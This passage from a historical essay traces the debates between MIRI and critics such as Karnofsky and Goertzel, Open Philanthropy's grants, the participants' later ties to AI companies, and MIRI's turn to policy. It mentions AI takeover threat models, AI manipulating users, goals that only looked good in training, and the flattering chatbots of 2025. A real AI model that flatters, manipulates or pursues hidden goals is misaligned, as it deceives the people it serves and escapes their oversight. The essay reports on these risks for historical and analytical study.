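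He asked whether the institute meant to build a Friendly AI itself or to publish results for others to use. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing results to an AGI project 30 years later and making its machine safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser said the fastest route to AGI was probably a huge patchwork of machine learning and specialised programs, which is very different from what a safety-minded team would design. This was a good forecast about machine learning, but awkward for the institute, whose theory was meant for the slower, safety-minded kind of project.

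Steinhardt had more faith in statistical testing than Yudkowsky, who said he would happily accept a statistical guarantee of 99.999 per cent but doubted that testing could provide even 90 per cent. If someone draws 1,000 good items from a barrel whose contents never change, the next one will probably be good too. But when a machine passes 10,000 simulated trials and then acts in the real world as a superintelligence, the conditions have changed, so the trials don't provide the same assurance.

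The participants later agreed on a list of their disagreements, which MIRI (2014) published. Steinhardt drafted it, and Yudkowsky rewrote the entries that he thought described his views badly. These are some of them:

| Question | The visitors | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Can people build an AI that only answers questions? | Relatively plausible (Amodei, Steinhardt) | Really hard |
| Can people examine what is going on inside it? | Should not be too hard (Amodei, Steinhardt) | Often opaque at first, and only partly clear later |
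| Might an AI pursue smiling faces instead of happiness? | Failures of this kind seem implausible (Amodei, Steinhardt) | An example of a worrying kind of failure |
| When should people solve the hardest safety problems? | Later, with help from advanced tool AI (Karnofsky) | By then there may be no time |
| Is it easy to get people to rally behind safety? | Relatively easy (Karnofsky, Amodei) | Hard |

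Amodei and Steinhardt were closer to right on the first question, since companies had built general question-answering systems within a decade. Yudkowsky was closer on the second. He was arguably closer on the third too, because the flattering chatbots of 2025 were a mild case of a machine that pleases people instead of helping them.

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met again on 16 January 2014 to discuss existential risk in general. They misunderstood one another for much of the first nine pages of the transcript, because Karnofsky took the term to mean events that would kill everyone more or less at once, while the other two meant anything that left humanity far short of its potential.

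In the transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human control over nature, which stayed flat for most of history and rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. Nobody fully understood why the rise had begun, so he thought people should fear any disaster big enough to interrupt it, whether or not it could kill everyone. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each showing a large catastrophe with a thin slice for extinction. Yudkowsky accepted both charts but thought AI was different because it could break with current trends altogether. When he later asked whether their different pictures of AI explained the whole disagreement, Karnofsky thought this was possible.

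They also disagreed about aid. According to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that faster economic growth might do harm in the long run, because extra money and people speed up ordinary AI research more easily than safety research, which is harder to divide among many researchers. They were much less sure of this than of the intelligence explosion. Karnofsky argued that people who simply tried to do good had a far better record than people who tried to predict where everything was going.

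But Karnofsky was already prepared to fund work on existential risk. Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before he funded work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky answered, "less than Good Ventures has." Good Ventures, which GiveWell advised, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Karnofsky still objected to people who read Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* and concluded that existential risk was the best cause without checking how much others were already doing about it. Yudkowsky agreed and offered to issue a joint statement.

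### What Karnofsky took back in 2016

On 6 September 2016, Karnofsky announced that he had changed from a sceptic of funding work on AI risk to an advocate. He summarised the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and described it at much greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He was executive director of Open Philanthropy, formerly GiveWell Labs.

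Karnofsky's main retraction was of his 2012 assumption that any topic this important would have a community of qualified experts somewhere, and that the institute's staff were not those experts. He had reasoned that if the real experts ignored the institute, they probably had strong objections that they hadn't bothered to write down. His best guess was that the objection had to do with tools and agents. By 2016 he had concluded that no such community existed. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the relevant staff at the institute.

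He credited this change mostly to what he had seen of AI researchers:

- **2013:** He moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons for dismissing them.
- **2014:** Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, it drew a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem.
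- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. After hearing reports from it, Karnofsky decided that his guess about strong hidden objections had been wrong.

He retracted less of what he had said about tool AI. He now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible, but still thought it had some potential. He did not say that he now accepted the argument that a working tool would manipulate its users.

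He gave two reasons for this partial retreat. One was that he hadn't seen any AI researcher use an argument like his against Bostrom, which made him doubt that the distinction between tools and agents was important. This is a weak reason, because he had just concluded that these researchers had hardly thought about the subject. The second, better reason was that reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and the new neural networks were extremely hard to interpret. In 2012 he had thought both were possible but unlikely. The agents that companies have released since then support this second reason.

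Karnofsky also changed his mind about the people around the institute, many of whom had become part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He had once found them interesting but thought they had achieved little, and had worried that his own taste for their style of argument was a weakness. By 2016 he considered effective altruists the nearest thing his organisation had to a peer group. He found that key staff at the institute and at Bostrom's group in Oxford rarely relied on tiny chances of huge benefits, and usually argued that the scenarios they feared had a probability of at least 1 or 10 per cent. He cited the January 2014 conversation as one thing that had persuaded him. Shulman's reasoning particularly impressed him, and he thought the institute had become much better run.

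His third change of mind was more general. He had believed that hardly anyone does much good without feedback, by which he meant trying something, seeing how it goes, adjusting it and trying again. His 2012 attack on the institute's "bet" on an untested theory was based on this belief. He now thought reasoning alone sometimes worked. His team had gone through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and many had involved less feedback than he expected. He had also read about the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued from simple principles for women's equal rights and the abolition of slavery.

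He kept much of his old position. He still thought that feedback was very valuable, that most effective altruists underrated it, and that it was unwise to act on an argument just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He thought someone with little time to investigate could reasonably give to GiveWell's top charities, and he rejected the claim that this was irrational for a person who cared about future generations. He added that he had doubted the institute early on partly because its staff had seriously considered building an AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, a reason he had left out in 2012.

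Karnofsky didn't think he had been careless. He wrote that he had changed his mind because of new observations, not because he had discovered a fallacy. That seems fair, but it limits what his change of mind can prove. He had learned that the experts had no secret refutation of the institute's argument. This removes a reason to dismiss the argument but doesn't show that it is correct.

### The grants

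Open Philanthropy began funding the institute the same year:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | General support for one year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support over two years |

According to Open Philanthropy, a separate $150,000 funded stipends for programmers who wanted to retrain for AI safety work. The grants total about $14.8 million.

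MIRI (2016) announced that the first grant was the largest the institute had ever received, but Open Philanthropy made it "despite our strong reservations". In an earlier technical review, Open Philanthropy's advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, strongly agreed that the institute's research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let the institute hire four to six more researchers.

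Open Philanthropy had several reasons for giving anything at all. It was unsure of its own judgement, because few people were qualified to assess such unusual work. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longer than its other advisers, was also the most optimistic about the institute. Open Philanthropy valued having some researchers who looked for ways that standard approaches might fail. It also wanted to recognise the institute for describing the problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else paid attention. Part of the money compensated the institute for the time its staff had spent answering questions.

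Besides its reservations about the research, Open Philanthropy thought the institute's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, or unwilling to work on it for fear of being associated with the institute. If so, the institute had partly caused the silence that Karnofsky once took as evidence against it.

A year later Open Philanthropy multiplied its annual support by two and a half. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* credits a very positive review by an outstanding but unnamed machine learning researcher. The review concerned "logical induction", the institute's method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that a program has not had time to prove. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research overall, but thought there was now a much stronger case that it had a "nontrivial chance" of being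 extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to the institute would look like an endorsement.

This had the kind of support Karnofsky had asked for, praise from an outside expert, though one favourable reviewer is not much evidence. It might otherwise look like the argument from tiny chances that he had rejected.

Open Philanthropy explained its later grants in less detail. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it writes that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant three times as large. That grant and the money still due from 2019 together covered roughly 60 per cent of the institute's expected budget for two years, according to MIRI (2020). In 2016 Open Philanthropy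 had warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The only new evidence about the research that it gave when explaining the later grants was the 2017 review.

### Where the people went

Muehlhauser left the institute in 2015 for GiveWell, and later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy. Beckstead, who had helped write the outline for Muehlhauser's 2012 reply, also joined Open Philanthropy. He was the main investigator for its 2016 and 2017 grants to the institute, and in 2016 he shared a house with Karnofsky. Christiano had collaborated with the institute before he advised Open Philanthropy on it. Open Philanthropy therefore had close ties to the institute it was evaluating, though it disclosed most of them and still declined to make the larger grant in 2016.

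Amodei, who had been on the 2011 call and reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 post, later worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that he is its chief executive and she is its president. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in the same round. Tallinn has therefore funded both an institute that wants companies to stop building more powerful AI and one of the companies building it.

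Karnofsky's ties are closer. He and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and he married Daniela Amodei in August 2017, according to the *Holden Karnofsky* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, a seat he received when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and that her brother worked at OpenAI.

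Karnofsky narrowed his work to AI in 2023, as 80,000 Hours reported in its interview with him. He left Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, in April 2024. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported the move before the company announced it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff who works mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. He says he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

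These ties could not have influenced what he wrote in 2012, and Anthropic did not exist when he changed his mind in 2016. They are relevant to what he and Amodei have written since, especially about whether a careful company should keep building advanced AI. Both men would lose a great deal if governments agreed with the institute, though their arguments may still be right.

### Goertzel since 2012

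Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to change Karnofsky's mind, but Goertzel raised the same objection to it that he had raised to the institute in 2010. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) found that nearly all of the book's core ideas had appeared earlier, or at about the same time, in Yudkowsky's work. He thought Yudkowsky stated them more bluntly, which made both men's claims easier to see. He accepted that their arguments had some logical basis, but complained that they showed only that a terrible outcome was possible, and that people then talked as if they had shown it was likely. Goertzel had counted Bostrom as an ally against the Scary Idea five years earlier, and this criticism makes that harder to do.

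Goertzel also developed his doubts about goals in the paper. He argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky pictured every intelligent system as a maximiser of rewards, and so blamed AI in general for the dangers of that one design. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps reorganising itself as it develops together with its surroundings. The distinction is reasonable, but it does little to ease concern about the systems companies have built since, because reinforcement learning is an important part of their training.

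Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Goertzel responded within weeks in the essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He agreed that nobody could rule out AGI leading to extinction, but thought this was far from showing that extinction would happen. In his view, an AGI's values will depend on how people design it, what they use it for and how they raise it.

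This is very close to his 2010 reply to Salamon that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He still believes that people will learn to make AGI safe by building it, and still distrusts plans that leave the work to a small group. His preferred safeguard has changed more. In 2011 he reluctantly considered a single powerful AI that would watch over the world, but he now emphasises decentralised development that no single company or government controls. Since 2017 he has run SingularityNET, a project that aims to build AGI this way, so he too has a stake in the debate.

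### The institute after 2015

The institute had already reversed itself once, long before Karnofsky or Goertzel criticised it. According to MIRI's 2024 update on its mission and strategy, its founders originally wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to the safety problem around 2003. The institute's later impatience with similar hopes was partly a reaction to its own earlier view.

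The institute changed the direction of its research several times after 2015. In May 2016 it added a programme on machine learning to its more abstract work, and in 2017 it started new projects that it hoped would be more promising. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default, which left outsiders even less able to apply the tests Karnofsky had asked for. In December 2020, eight months after its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, the institute reported that it had made little progress on the 2017 projects and that its leaders were looking for a better approach.

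In late 2021 the institute hosted a long series of written debates, beginning with one between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky, Tallinn, Christiano and Shulman took part later, ten years after the first emails about tool AI.

By January 2024 the institute had concluded that safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It prioritised policy and public communication over technical work, and set out to persuade governments to agree on an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Some supporters wondered whether it was suited to this, and one commented on the update to ask how confident the staff were that a research organisation could make a difference in policy.

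The 2025 book was the most prominent result of the new strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Because developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, a system may end up with strange goals that happened to produce good behaviour in training. This argument does not depend on a program that rewrites its own source code, an idea central to the institute's case in 2008. In May 2026 Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, was still arguing for a treaty, in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

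The institute's response to its early critics is therefore mixed:

| Criticism from 2010–2012 | The institute's later position |
|---|---|
| It was badly run (Karnofsky) | Accepted in 2012 |
| It had not published a full argument for the Scary Idea (Goertzel) | Accepted by Muehlhauser in 2012; the book now makes the argument for general readers |
| Its theory would probably not help when AGI arrived (Karnofsky) | Accepted in part: it doubts that any such theory will be ready in time, but not that people need one |
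| Tool AI would be a safer route (Karnofsky) | Rejected: training for harder tasks tends to turn tools into agents |
| Disaster is possible but not shown to be likely (Goertzel) | Rejected more firmly than before |
| People can learn safety from early AGI systems (Goertzel) | Rejected: what works on weak systems may fail on the first superintelligence, with no second try |
| Nobody can stop AGI from being developed (Goertzel) | Rejected, though the institute once had similar doubts |

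The last row shows the biggest change in what the institute wants people to do. Yudkowsky had little faith in regulation in 2008, when AI seemed to need only ordinary computers. Training the most capable models now requires enormous numbers of specialised chips, made by a few companies and housed in data centres that are hard to hide. A ban on training such models is therefore easier to enforce than it looked in 2008, at least until better methods mean that far fewer chips are needed. The institute now spends much of its effort asking governments for the kind of security measures that Karnofsky had thought necessary against reckless developers.
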